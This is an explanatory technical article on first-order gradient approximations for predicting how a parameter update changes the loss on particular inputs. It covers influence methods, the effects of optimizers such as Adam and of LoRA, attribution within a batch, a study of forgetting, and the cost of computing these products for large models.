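# First-order gradient approximations for predicting how a parameter update changes the loss on particular inputs

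## The approximation and what it predicts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are changed during training. A change that makes the network more accurate on one input can make it less accurate on another. The first-order gradient approximation estimates the effect on any single input without running the adjusted network on it. It multiplies the amount each parameter moved by how steeply the network's error on that input rises or falls as that parameter changes. The sum of these products is the estimated change in error.

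Researchers use the estimate to trace changes in a model's behaviour to the training examples that caused them, to forecast what the model will get worse at with further training, and to choose training data. The estimate is often very accurate for one small training step but often poor over thousands of steps, because the gradients are accurate only near the parameter values where they were computed.

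### Parameters, loss, gradient and update

The full list of parameters, θ, has billions of entries in a large language model and two in the worked example below.

The loss measures the model's error. The 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* describes the usual choice, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.36 when that probability is 0.70, 1.2 when it is 0.30, and zero only when it is 1. People who train models mostly watch the average loss over many examples, but this section is about the per-example loss, which is the loss on one input with its correct answer. The probe input is the input whose loss someone wants to predict, and it need not have appeared in training.

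The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. An entry of −2 means that raising that parameter by a tiny amount lowers the loss by about twice that amount. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, moves the parameters the opposite way. It multiplies the gradient by a small positive number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the parameters. The parameter update, Δ, is the vector of changes actually made to the parameters.

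Computing a gradient over a whole data set at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one randomly drawn example at a time, or a small batch. Grosse points out in *Taylor Approximations* that the gradient over a data set is the average of the gradients of its individual examples. A step that lowers the average loss may well raise the loss on particular inputs whose own gradients point in other directions. Predicting the change in loss for each input separately can identify those inputs.

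### The first-order formula

With one parameter the idea is school calculus: if the loss has a slope of 3 at the current value and the parameter moves by 0.01, the loss goes up by about 0.03. With many parameters the contributions add. Taylor's theorem gives

L(θ + Δ) = L(θ) + ∇L(θ) · Δ + remainder

where the dot stands for the dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and sum). Both L and ∇L belong to the probe input here, and the gradient is the one at θ, before the update. In the words of Rosenberg, in *Directional Derivatives and First Order Approximations*, the formula approximates the value at the new location "using only information about" the function at the old one. It becomes exact only as the step shrinks to nothing, but the remainder goes to zero faster than the length of the step does, which is why small steps come out well.

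The theorem requires a loss that is differentiable at θ. Many networks contain units with a kink, such as the ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input. Grosse thinks one can usually compute the derivatives anyway and ignore the problem, although the approximation will be inaccurate exactly at the kink.

The predicted change is ∇L(θ) · Δ, the dot product of the gradient and the update. If it is negative, the loss should fall, and the predicted decrease is its negative. The actual change is the probe's loss after the update minus its loss before, and the remainder is the actual change minus the predicted change. Signs need care in the literature because many papers score a training example by how much it reduces the loss, so that positive is good. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (Sundararajan and Krichene, 2022) defines influence this way. Its running text gives the key product a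 minus sign, but the formula just below, which fits the paper's definition, has none.

A dot product also equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The predicted change is therefore large when the probe's loss is sensitive to the parameters (a long gradient), the update is large, and the two vectors point in nearly the same or opposite directions. The predicted change has the same sign as the cosine. An update pointing directly against the probe's gradient, with a cosine of −1, gives the largest predicted decrease in loss for its length. An update at a right angle to the gradient gives a predicted change of zero, regardless of its length.

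Some methods keep only the cosine. *GRACE* (2026), a method for curating reasoning data, starts from the same expansion but compares steps by the cosine between each step's gradient and a target gradient, to reduce the effect of gradient scale. This is reasonable for ranking, but it no longer predicts a change in loss because the cosine leaves out the gradients' lengths.

Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, measured the angle between the gradients for a fact and its negation in the language models Qwen3 and Olmo3. They used the gradient of a score for each statement, such as its log probability, and the same formula applies to a score as to a loss. If every small update that raised a fact's score lowered its negation's score by the same amount, the two gradients would point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. The measured cosine was about +0.85, so a typical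 small update that makes the model more confident of a fact also tends to make it more confident of the negation.

The gradients in that measurement cover only the network's last block and output layer, so the figure may differ over all the parameters. A better step is still possible at 0.85. When the two gradients have similar lengths, moving along their difference raises one score and lowers the other, but gradient descent on the fact alone does not move in that direction.

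### One step on one training example

Suppose the update comes from one step of SGD on a single training example. Then Δ = −η∇L_train(θ), and putting this into the formula gives

predicted change = −η ∇L_probe(θ) · ∇L_train(θ)

predicted decrease = η ∇L_probe(θ) · ∇L_train(θ)

So the predicted decrease is the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, a step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers it on the probe. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives this derivation and calls examples that lower the probe's loss "proponents" and those that raise it "opponents". When the step uses a batch of b examples, the update averages their gradients, so each example contributes 1/b of the decrease predicted for it alone.

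The product is symmetric, so at a given θ and learning rate, a step on example A changes the loss on B by the same amount, to first order, as a step on B would change the loss on A. Sundararajan and Krichene use this symmetry to prove that, under SGD with independently drawn batches, and with training data and later use coming from the same distribution, each person's data on average improves other people's predictions as much as other people's data improves that person's. If the training example and the probe are the same, the predicted decrease is η times the squared length of the gradient, which is never negative.

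All this assumes plain gradient descent. Adam and similar optimizers rescale each parameter's step separately, so the update no longer points along the negative gradient, and the dot product of the two gradients is only a proxy for the change in loss. The dot product of the probe's gradient with the actual update is still correct to first order under any optimizer if the step is small.

### A worked example

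Logistic regression is a simple example. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results to get a score z, and converts z into a probability ŷ = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) that the label is 1. The gradient of its cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is (ŷ − y) times the input, where y is the true label, 0 or 1.

Suppose a model has weights (0.5, −0.5) and no constant term, and the probe input is (1, 2) with label 1. The score is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, which gives ŷ = 0.3775 and a loss of −ln 0.3775 = 0.974. The gradient is (0.3775 − 1) × (1, 2) = (−0.622, −1.245). Both entries are negative, so raising either weight would lower the loss.

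Now train for one step on the input (2, 1), also with label 1, at a learning rate of 0.1. The score for this input is 0.5 and ŷ = 0.6225, so its gradient is −0.3775 × (2, 1) = (−0.755, −0.3775). Multiplying by −0.1 gives the update (0.0755, 0.03775). The predicted change in the probe's loss is

(−0.622 × 0.0755) + (−1.245 × 0.03775) = −0.0940

The actual change is found by applying the update and running the model again. The weights become (0.5755, −0.4622), the probe's score rises to −0.349 and its loss drops to 0.883. The actual change is therefore −0.0913, and the remainder is +0.0027, about 3% of the change. The predicted change, −0.0940, is also the product of the length of the probe's gradient (1.392), the length of the update (0.0844) and the cosine of the angle between them (−0.8).

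Other training examples, each tried from the same starting weights and at the same learning rate, show how the cosine works.

| Training example for the single step | Cosine of probe gradient and update | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), label 1 | −0.8 | −0.0940 | −0.0913 |
| (2, 1), label 0 | +0.8 | +0.1550 | +0.1621 |
| (2, −1), label 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2), label 1 (the probe itself) | −1 | −0.1937 | −0.1821 |

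Flipping the training label turns a helpful step into a harmful one. It also makes the step bigger, because the model favoured label 1 and so was further from the flipped label. In every row with a change, the actual loss is slightly higher than predicted, because the loss in logistic regression is convex (bowl-shaped) and never falls below its tangent. The loss of a multi-layer network is not convex, so the actual loss can be higher or lower than predicted. Close agreement over a single step also occurs in large models. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports a squared correlation of about 1 between a gradient product and the exact one-step reduction in loss during language model fine-tuning.

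The dot product of the two gradients in the first row equals the model's error on the probe, times its error on the training example, times the dot product of the two inputs: −0.6225 × −0.3775 × 4 = 0.940. A training example that the model already gets right has an error near zero, so training on it barely changes the parameters. Training on an input that has little in common with the probe does change the parameters, but it hardly changes the probe's loss.

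Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, applies the same factoring to neural networks. The empirical neural tangent kernel replaces the dot product of the inputs. It is a table of dot products between the gradients of the network's outputs on one input and the gradients of its outputs on the other. The kernel measures how far a step on one input moves the outputs on the other, and it depends on the current parameters, so it can change during training. In Ren's example with handwritten digits, a step on an image of a 4 also raises the probability the network gives to "4" on an image of a 9, but barely changes its prediction for a 0, because a 4 is more similar to a 9 than to a 0, for the network as well as for people.

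### Origins

The use of first-order Taylor approximations to decide what a network should learn from goes back at least to *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017). Graves and colleagues wanted a signal that took little compute and showed how much a network was learning from each example, so that an algorithm could choose the next task. Measuring the loss again after each step requires an extra pass through the network. The first-order approximation needs only the squared length of the gradient, and they named this measure gradient prediction gain. They also warned that it is a biased measure of real progress and favours tasks whose loss varies a lot.

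In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) used the dot product of two different gradients to help a model learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. Their method stores some examples from each old task and requires the gradient on the new example to have a non-negative dot product with the gradient on each old task's stored examples. If a product is negative, the step is expected to raise the loss on that old task, so the method alters the step. They justify this test by assuming that the function is locally linear, "as it happens around small optimization steps".

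Pruthi and colleagues used the gradient product to measure the influence of a training example on a test example. They started from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the difference between a function's values at two points is the sum of its small changes along a path between them. Their method, TracIn, scores each pair of examples by adding up their gradient products over the steps that used the training example.

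### Three questions for one formula

The same dot product now serves for questions that differ in what the update is and in how far the parameters travel.

The approximation can estimate the effect of a past update, recorded as the difference between two saved copies of the parameters, or checkpoints. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) compute the gradient of each example's loss at one checkpoint and take its dot product with the parameter change between that checkpoint and the next. They split the result along chosen directions in parameter space to find moments when a group of examples suddenly improves while the overall loss curve stays smooth. Because they choose directions in which the loss curves sharply, they add a second-order correction, though in practice it made little difference. These estimates are easy to check, since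 anyone with both checkpoints can compute the actual change in loss.

**What would a candidate training example do?** The formula can predict the effect of an update that has not been made, and may never be made, from the step each candidate would cause. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) does this at every step of language model pretraining. It draws more candidates than it needs and scores each by taking the dot product of the gradient on a small validation set and the candidate's update direction under the current optimizer, then subtracting a penalty for similarity to candidates already chosen. High-scoring candidates go into the batch. The validation set serves as the probe, so the score predicts the change in average loss over the set, and the loss on individual inputs may still rise. Pruthi and colleagues also allow for scoring an example that was never in the training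 data, to estimate the influence it would have had if training had visited it at the saved checkpoints.

A first-order approximation can estimate how a whole training run changes a sample's loss by taking the dot product of the loss gradient at the start and the total change in parameters. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) does this with a reference model as the starting point and a fine-tuned version of that model as the end point. It then replaces the gradient with the single step that gradient descent on the sample would take. The sample's predicted loss falls if that step and the fine-tuning moved the parameters in broadly the same direction. TracIn's sum instead uses gradients recomputed during training, so each term covers only a short part of the path.

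The distance the parameters move matters because the predicted change grows in proportion to it, while the leading part of the Taylor remainder grows with its square. If a run moves the parameters a hundred times as far as one step, in the same direction, the predicted change grows by a factor of 100 and the leading part of the remainder by a factor of 10,000. By this estimate, a remainder that was 3% of the predicted change after one step would be three times the predicted change by the end of the run.

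## Writing down the parameter update

You can apply the first-order formula to any update Δ, so a prediction can be wrong because Δ is wrong, even when curvature is negligible. For a past step, the right Δ is the difference between the checkpoints before and after the step, if they are stored precisely enough. But one step often changes a parameter by less than the rounding error of the 16-bit formats in which people usually publish models.

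We need the optimizer's formula for computing updates from gradients to calculate a step before it is taken or to identify which training examples were responsible for it. Subtracting the old parameters from the new ones gives only the total change after the step.

### From gradients to a step

Many training runs clip the batch's average gradient, g = (g₁ + … + g_b)/b, before using it. If its length ‖g‖ exceeds a threshold c, the code multiplies g by c/‖g‖. Clipping doesn't change the gradient's direction, so under SGD it shrinks the predicted change in loss without changing its sign. But the scaling factor depends on the whole batch, so one example with a very long gradient reduces the contribution of all the others.

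SGD with momentum steps along a running sum of gradients instead of the latest one:

z_t = μz_{t−1} + g_t,  Δ = −ηz_t

A gradient from k steps ago has weight μᵏ. At the common setting μ = 0.9, the weights add up to 10 over a long run, so the current batch has only a tenth of the total weight. The predicted loss change is the sum of −η∇L_probe · g_t, from the current gradient, and −ημ∇L_probe · z_{t−1}, from stored gradients. The second term is fixed before the current batch is drawn and can have the opposite sign to the first.

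Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

Both start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ to get m̂ and v̂. The update is

Δ = −η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

with every operation done separately for each parameter. The constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradients have recently been small gets a small divisor, and therefore a larger step for the same gradient.

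AdamW also subtracts ηλθ, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. This weight decay adds −ηλ∇L_probe · θ to the predicted change in loss. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce forgetting, includes this term in its dot product and breaks the product down by parameter. Its method applies only the parameter changes that are not expected to raise the loss it protects. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, point out that the current training token does not cause the weight decay part of the update. Weight decay adds the same amount to the prediction for every candidate example, so it cannot change their ranking, but it can change the sign of the predicted change.

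### How Adam can reverse the sign

Suppose a model has two parameters, the training gradient is (1, 0.01) and the probe's gradient is (1, −2). One SGD step gives Δ = −η(1, 0.01), so

predicted change = −η(1 × 1 − 2 × 0.01) = −0.98η

and the probe's loss should fall. On Adam's first step the corrected averages are m̂ = g and v̂ = g². Their ratio g/|g| keeps only the sign of each entry, which gives Δ = −η(1, 1) and

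predicted change = −η(1 × 1 − 2 × 1) = +η

With Adam, the same batch should now raise the probe's loss. The training example's loss barely depends on the second parameter, so SGD hardly moves that parameter. Adam moves it as far as the first, and the probe's loss is most sensitive to it. Clipping makes no difference because Adam's first step does not depend on the length of the gradient, apart from the tiny effect of ε. On later steps, v̂ averages over many batches, so the size of a parameter's step depends on how its recent gradients compare with their usual size.

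*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of score for training examples with the actual changes in validation loss after explicit one-step Adam updates. Scores based on Adam's update direction had a correlation of about 0.999 with the actual changes. Scores based on the dot product of two raw gradients reached 0.84 and varied more with the learning rate. A correlation of 0.84 is enough for a rough ranking, but many examples with small effects could still get the wrong sign.

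Ding and colleagues also estimated each example's value by retraining on random subsets, once with SGD and once with Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. Such estimates are noisy, which may partly explain the low correlation, but the result fits the arithmetic above, in which how much an example helps also depends on the optimizer.

### LoRA and the first step

LoRA restricts which parameters an update can change. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds a product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the effective weight is W = W₀ + sBA, where s is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and adapters of rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The usual initialization sets B to zero and fills A with random numbers, so the model starts out unchanged.

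Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix W. The chain rule gives the adapter gradients

∇_B L = sGAᵀ,  ∇_A L = sBᵀG

With B = 0, the gradient of A is zero, and only B moves on the first step. Under SGD the effective weight changes by −ηs²G_train AᵀA, which gives

predicted change = −ηs² (G_probe Aᵀ) · (G_train Aᵀ)

This is the gradient-gradient product from full fine-tuning, except that the random matrix A first projects both gradients. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) therefore describes LoRA as gradient compression, and shows that the same expression remains the leading term over a short period of training in which both matrices change.

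The compression can also reverse the sign of the predicted loss change. Suppose a weight matrix has a single row of two entries, the training gradient is (1, 1), the probe gradient is (1, −2), and A = (1, 0) with s = 1. The predicted change is +η for full fine-tuning with SGD, but −η for LoRA, because LoRA cannot move the second entry on this step. *LARC* (2026) shows that the first LoRA update is proportional to the full gradient on average over random choices of A, but each run has only one A and can move the weights only within the directions A selects. If both LoRA matrices started at zero, neither would receive a gradient and plain SGD would never move them.

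There are two ways to write the prediction for LoRA. One takes the dot product of the adapters' gradients and the adapters' changes. The other, which *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) derives, takes the dot product of the full-weight gradient and the change in the effective weight. The two agree for a small step but can differ a great deal over a whole run. This is because A contributes nothing to the first dot product when the gradients are taken at the start, however far A later moves, while the change in the effective weight includes that movement.

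### Dividing the credit within a batch

Under plain SGD, example i contributes −(η/b)∇L_probe · g_i to the predicted change, whatever else is in the batch, and the contributions add up exactly to the prediction for the step. (Clipping spoils the independence but not the sum.)

This does not hold for Adam because it divides by a quantity that depends on the square of the batch gradient. Suppose a batch contains two examples, A and B, whose gradients for a single parameter are 3 and −1. The average gradient is 1, so on Adam's first step both optimizers move the parameter by −η.

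| Method of dividing the step | A's part | B's part | Sum | Actual movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, half of each gradient | −1.5η | +0.5η | −η | −η |
| Adam, each example run alone | −η | +η | 0 | −η |
| Adam, scaling frozen at its value for the full batch | −1.5η | +0.5η | −η | −η |

Running Adam on each example alone gives parts that cancel, although the real step was not zero. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) works out the general case. If the batch gradient g changes by ξ, the average m changes by exactly (1 − β₁)ξ, while v changes by (1 − β₂)(2gξ + ξ²). Because of the cross term 2gξ, the effect of one example depends on the others.

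The usual workaround appears in the last row of the table. Treat the scaling as a fixed list of per-parameter factors, P, which absorbs the learning rate, the corrections and the division by √v̂ + ε. The update is then linear in the gradients again:

Δ = −Pβ₁m_{t−1} − (1 − β₁)P(g₁ + … + g_b)/b

Any weight decay is a separate term. Each example's share of the predicted change is −((1 − β₁)/b)∇L_probe · Pg_i, which is proportional to the dot product of the probe gradient and the example's rescaled training gradient. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, similarly divide a step, but among parts of the training loss instead of examples. They keep a separate running average m for each part and apply one shared adaptive learning rate, so the pieces add up exactly to Adam's step.

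Frozen shares account for a step that happened, but they do not predict what the step would have been without a particular example. In the table, subtracting B's share of +0.5η from the step gives −1.5η, but without B, Adam would still have moved the parameter by −η. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) therefore removes an example from the batch gradient before passing that gradient through AdamW, instead of subtracting the example's share from the parameters afterwards.

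The difference is largest early in training, when the current gradient makes up most of v. With β₂ = 0.999, v later averages over roughly a thousand steps, so one batch hardly affects it. Results from Ding and colleagues fit this pattern. Their version of the workaround takes the scaling from the previous step, and its scores correlated at 0.98 with the full Adam-aware scores in their main test, but at only 0.75 in a test restricted to the first ten steps.

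Some tools instead estimate how Adam would step if a given example arrived next. The software library *dattri-LLM* (2026) computes the direction of that step from the averages m and v stored just before it, and the data-selection methods LESS and OptiSelect use such directions to score candidates. These scores compare hypothetical steps, which need not add up to a real step.

A one-step share also leaves out most of an example's eventual effect. With β₁ = 0.9, a gradient enters m with a weight of 0.1, then contributes with weight 0.09 on the next step, 0.081 on the one after, and so on. The weights total 1, so nine-tenths of the gradient's direct effect comes on later steps. Liu and Li track these delayed effects, as does AdamW-influence, a method for attributing whole training runs.

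### Stored history against the current gradient

The term −Pβ₁m_{t−1} is the same for every example in the current batch, so it can be left out when ranking them. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, October 2026) showed that the term is needed to predict what the step will do to a probe. The paper splits each Adam update into stored history, h = −Pβ₁m_{t−1}, and the current gradient's part, c = −P(1 − β₁)g_t, and takes the dot product of each with the gradient of the loss on an old task.

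They trained three small language models (Pythia-410M, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen3-0.6B) for 600 updates to classify film reviews by sentiment, then for 128 updates to classify news by topic. Adam's stored averages carried over from the first task to the second. Every answer was a single token. The new task's answer tokens overlapped with the old ones in nine of the 18 runs ("shared") but not in the other nine ("disjoint").

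The old-task loss is the sum of two parts, confusion and leakage. *Confusion* is the loss the model would have if it could choose only among the old answers. *Leakage* is the negative logarithm of the total probability the model gives to those answers, so it rises when probability moves to other tokens. Leakage rose in all 18 runs, while confusion fell in 16. In the three Pythia runs with disjoint answers, the models mostly stopped giving the old answers and their accuracy on the old task dropped to zero, but they still gave the correct old answer a higher probability than the wrong one for 63% to 81% of the texts.

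Ruscio and colleagues then replayed 13 of the runs, 1,664 updates in all, and computed the gradient of the leakage before every update. Summed over each run, stored history pushed leakage up and the current gradient pushed it down, in all 13. Some of the sums, in nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms), are:

| Run | Stored history | Current gradient | Predicted total | Actual change in leakage |
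|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, seed 61, disjoint | +11.183 | −2.709 | +8.474 | +10.536 |
| Pythia, seed 51, disjoint | +4.591 | −0.675 | +3.916 | +4.540 |
| SmolLM2, seed 52, disjoint | +1.859 | −0.195 | +1.664 | +1.878 |
| Pythia, seed 52, shared | +0.667 | −1.131 | −0.464 | +0.136 |

A prediction that used only the current gradient would have had the wrong sign in all 13 runs. Including the history corrects the sign in 11. In the other two, both Pythia runs with shared answers, the predicted total is still negative although leakage rose. The actual change exceeded the predicted total in all 13 runs, so the remainders accumulated in one direction, even though each prediction used a fresh gradient and covered only one step.

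The harmful history came from the new task, not the old one. Because m is a weighted sum of past gradients, its effect can be split by their age. New-task gradients that were 5 to 16 updates old raised leakage in all 13 replays, and so did those 17 or more updates old. Gradients 1 to 4 updates old lowered it in 12 of the 13. In the Pythia run with seed 51 and disjoint answers, the youngest group contributed −0.649 nats, the middle group +3.382 and the oldest +1.841, while everything inherited from the old task contributed +0.017. The oldest group contributed this much even though, at β₁ = 0.9, gradients of that age carry less than a fifth of the weight in the stored average.

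History's effect changed from one update to the next mainly because the history vector changed direction. The median cosine between consecutive history vectors was about 0.90 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 replays, compared with more than 0.99 for consecutive gradients of the old-task loss. This does not prove that gradients do harm because they are old, since the age groups also differ in their weights and in the stage of training at which the gradients arose. Ruscio and colleagues say they have not isolated staleness as the cause.

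To test whether history affects forgetting, they set m to zero at chosen points and kept the weights, the batch, v and the step counter. They also rescaled each block of the next step to the length it would have had without the reset, so that only its direction differed. The immediate effect of the reset differed between runs. At update 8 of one SmolLM2 run, the normal step raised the old-task loss by 0.080 nats and the reset step lowered it by 0.036. At the same point in a run with another seed, both steps lowered the loss, and the normal one lowered it more.

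Over 32 further updates, the reset gave a lower final old-task loss in all six Adam runs, averaged over three starting points per run. The mean reduction was 0.127 nats for Pythia and 0.267 for SmolLM2. Pythia's gain came entirely from leakage, since its confusion got worse. But a reset can also slow learning of the new task, and a model that has learned less of the new task may forget less of the old one for that reason. When Ruscio and colleagues compared Pythia branches at equal loss on the new task, the benefit nearly vanished. The reset branches were 0.026 nats better at one target and 0.004 worse at another. Plain SGD, which stores no history, also forgot a great deal in several runs. The experiments show that stored history changes how a step affects the old task, but they are weak evidence that clearing it is a good remedy for forgetting.

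Finally, they checked how well the dot product with the whole update predicted the result of individual steps. They sampled 96 cases from the Pythia and SmolLM2 runs, of which 87 passed their numerical checks, and found 19 in which one step raised the old-task loss by more than 0.05 nats. The first-order term dominated in 17 of these, meaning by their criteria that the predicted change was more than three-quarters of the actual one. In the other two, curvature added substantially to the rise, which in one case was predicted to be 0.049 nats and was actually 0.100 nats.

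None of the accepted cases had a clearly negative prediction followed by a large rise in loss, but in a separate experiment, where models learned made-up associations between objects and colours, four of 421 large increases followed a negative prediction. In the worst case, a step of OLMo-1B was predicted to lower the loss by 0.130 but raised it by 0.288.

The dot product with the real update also worked under other optimizers. Ruscio and colleagues used it to rank updates by how likely they were to cause a large increase in loss, then measured how often a harmful update ranked above a harmless one, where 50% is chance. For Pythia, this happened 97% to 99% of the time under SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, and Adam with β₁ = 0. For SmolLM2, it happened 66% to 98% of the time, and the lowest value came from runs with few large increases to rank.

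All of these results come from models with about a billion parameters or fewer and from answers one token long. The classification runs all used the same two tasks in the same order, and nobody has yet tested whether the pattern holds for open-ended text. The 13 replays measured loss on only 32 texts each, and many of the runs are paired, so they are weaker evidence than 13 independent runs would be. Of the 252 sampled and specially selected steps for Pythia and SmolLM2, 48 failed at least one numerical check and remain unresolved, all of them from Pythia. First-order predictions may well do worst on steps like these, where the loss surface is hard to measure.

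### Which product to use

Predicting how a step changes a probe's loss requires taking the gradient-update product with the whole update, including momentum, scaling and weight decay. The update can be computed from either two checkpoints or the gradients and the optimizer's saved state. For LoRA, the update is the change in the effective weights, or in the adapters if the step is small.

The gradient-gradient product is the appropriate measure for comparing or crediting individual training examples if training used plain SGD. Under SGD with momentum, it gives an example's share of the immediate effect but not its delayed effect. Under Adam or AdamW, each training gradient must first be multiplied by the frozen scaling factors P. If a model was trained with Adam and its optimizer state wasn't saved, as with many published models, the raw gradient-gradient product is a fallback. It may still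 rank examples usefully, but its sign alone is weak evidence that training on an example would help or harm the probe.

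## Computing the dot products for large models

Applying an update and measuring the loss again gives the actual change, with no approximation error, and takes one forward pass (one run of the network) per probe. This is usually the better choice for a single update. The approximation saves work when there are many possible updates and many probes.

Suppose there are 10,000 candidate training examples and 1,000 probe inputs. Testing every pair directly takes 10,000 trial updates with 1,000 loss evaluations after each, or 10 million evaluations in total. The first-order formula takes 11,000 gradients and 10 million dot products. Computing a gradient takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, so the gradients are equivalent to about 33,000 passes. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a dot product takes roughly 1/500 of the arithmetic of a forward pass on a 500-token text, so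 the dot products add the equivalent of another 20,000 passes.

Memory is the harder problem. At four bytes per number, one gradient of this model takes up 28 GB, and 11,000 of them would take up 308 TB. Most of the methods below either avoid building the gradients or shorten them.

### One update and many probes

The predicted change, ∇L(θ) · Δ, is also a directional derivative, the rate at which the loss changes as the parameters start to move along Δ. Forward-mode differentiation computes this rate without building the gradient, by running the network on the probe and tracking how fast each intermediate value changes along the way. In the logistic regression example, the update was (0.0755, 0.03775) and the probe was (1, 2), so the score changes at a rate of 1 × 0.0755 + 2 × 0.03775 = 0.151. The loss changes by −0.6225 per unit of score, so the predicted change is −0.6225 × 0.151 = −0.0940,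 the same as before.

PyTorch and JAX both support forward-mode differentiation (*Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation*, 2025). It takes a single forward pass. Unlike backpropagation, it does not have to store the network's intermediate values (*Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning*, 2026). One pass can cover a whole batch of probes if the network processes each input independently, which rules out batch normalization. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) applies forward-mode differentiation to the language model Pythia-70M, at points along the straight line between consecutive checkpoints.

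A forward-mode pass takes more compute than the plain forward pass that would measure the actual change. It is useful when the first-order part is needed by itself, for example to find the remainder or to split a prediction between Adam's stored history and the current gradient. It can also rank many candidates for one probe. If the direction is the probe's gradient multiplied by Adam's frozen scaling factors P, one pass over a batch of candidates gives the dot product for each of them.

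A finite difference needs no differentiation at all. Graduate Descent's *Gradient-Vector Product* gives the formula

∇L(θ) · Δ ≈ [L(θ + εΔ) − L(θ − εΔ)] / 2ε

which takes two loss evaluations per probe. In the logistic regression example, even ε = 1 gives −0.0940, because the second-order terms on the two sides cancel. Subtracting the old loss from L(θ + Δ) would give the actual change, −0.0913.

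The step size ε can be too large or too small. *GradRepair-ODE* (2026) splits the error for a step of length h into a part that grows with h², from the shape of the loss, and a part that grows with 1/h, from rounding. Graduate Descent relays a rule for choosing ε: multiply the square root of the machine's relative precision by one plus the largest parameter, then divide by the largest entry of the update. In 32-bit arithmetic, with a largest parameter of 1 and a largest update entry of 0.00001, ε is about 70. The rule magnifies a typical small training step because rounding would otherwise hide the step's effect on the loss. It's sensible to try several values of ε and check that the answer stays the same.

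*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) uses finite differences to attribute a model's outputs to its training data. For each training example, the method simulates extra training with the example weighted slightly up and slightly down, and stores how the parameters move. Two forward passes then estimate the example's effect on any query. Ma and Nyarko tested this only on a network with 110,000 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 queries, the method would need 20 million forward passes and would have to store a parameter change the size of the model for every example. It is better suited to attributing many queries to a few large data sources, such as publishers who are owed payment.

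### Many pairs: the ghost dot product

Most parameters in a language model belong to linear layers, which multiply an input vector a by a weight matrix W. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to W is then the outer product gaᵀ, a table whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢaⱼ. The dot product of two such tables simplifies to

(g₁a₁ᵀ) · (g₂a₂ᵀ) = (a₁ · a₂)(g₁ · g₂)

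For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, the left side requires multiplying two matrices of 16.8 million numbers entry by entry. The right side takes two dot products of length 4,096, or about 8,200 multiplications, roughly 2,000 times fewer.

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), Wang, Mittal and colleagues call this the "ghost dot-product" because the program never creates the individual gradients. They adapted it from a technique for training models on private data. Backpropagation already computes a and g for every example, so they put the probe in the same batch as the training examples and run one backward pass on the summed loss. Each example's g stays separate because no other example's loss depends on that example. On GPT-2 small, training while computing these scores took almost the same time as ordinary training and was more than 30 times faster than computing a separate gradient for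 each example.

A text of T tokens has one a and one g per token, and the layer's gradient is the sum of T outer products. The dot product of two texts' gradients therefore runs over all pairs of tokens:

Σₜ Σₛ (a₁ₜ · a₂ₛ)(g₁ₜ · g₂ₛ)

The cost now grows with the square of the text length. Building a full gradient instead costs T × 16.8 million multiplications per text, but the program pays this only once, however many comparisons follow. The approximate numbers of multiplications for the 4,096 × 4,096 layer are:

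| Tokens per text | One pair, ghost | One pair, full gradients | 10,000 × 1,000 pairs, ghost | 10,000 × 1,000 pairs, full gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,200 | 50 million | 82 billion | 170 trillion |
| 512 | 2.1 billion | 17 billion | 21,000 trillion | 260 trillion |
| 4,096 | 137 billion | 137 billion | 1.4 million trillion | 920 trillion |

At 512 tokens, the ghost method takes eight times less computation for one pair but about 80 times more for all 10 million pairs. Storing every a and g takes less space than storing the full gradient only for texts shorter than 2,048 tokens.

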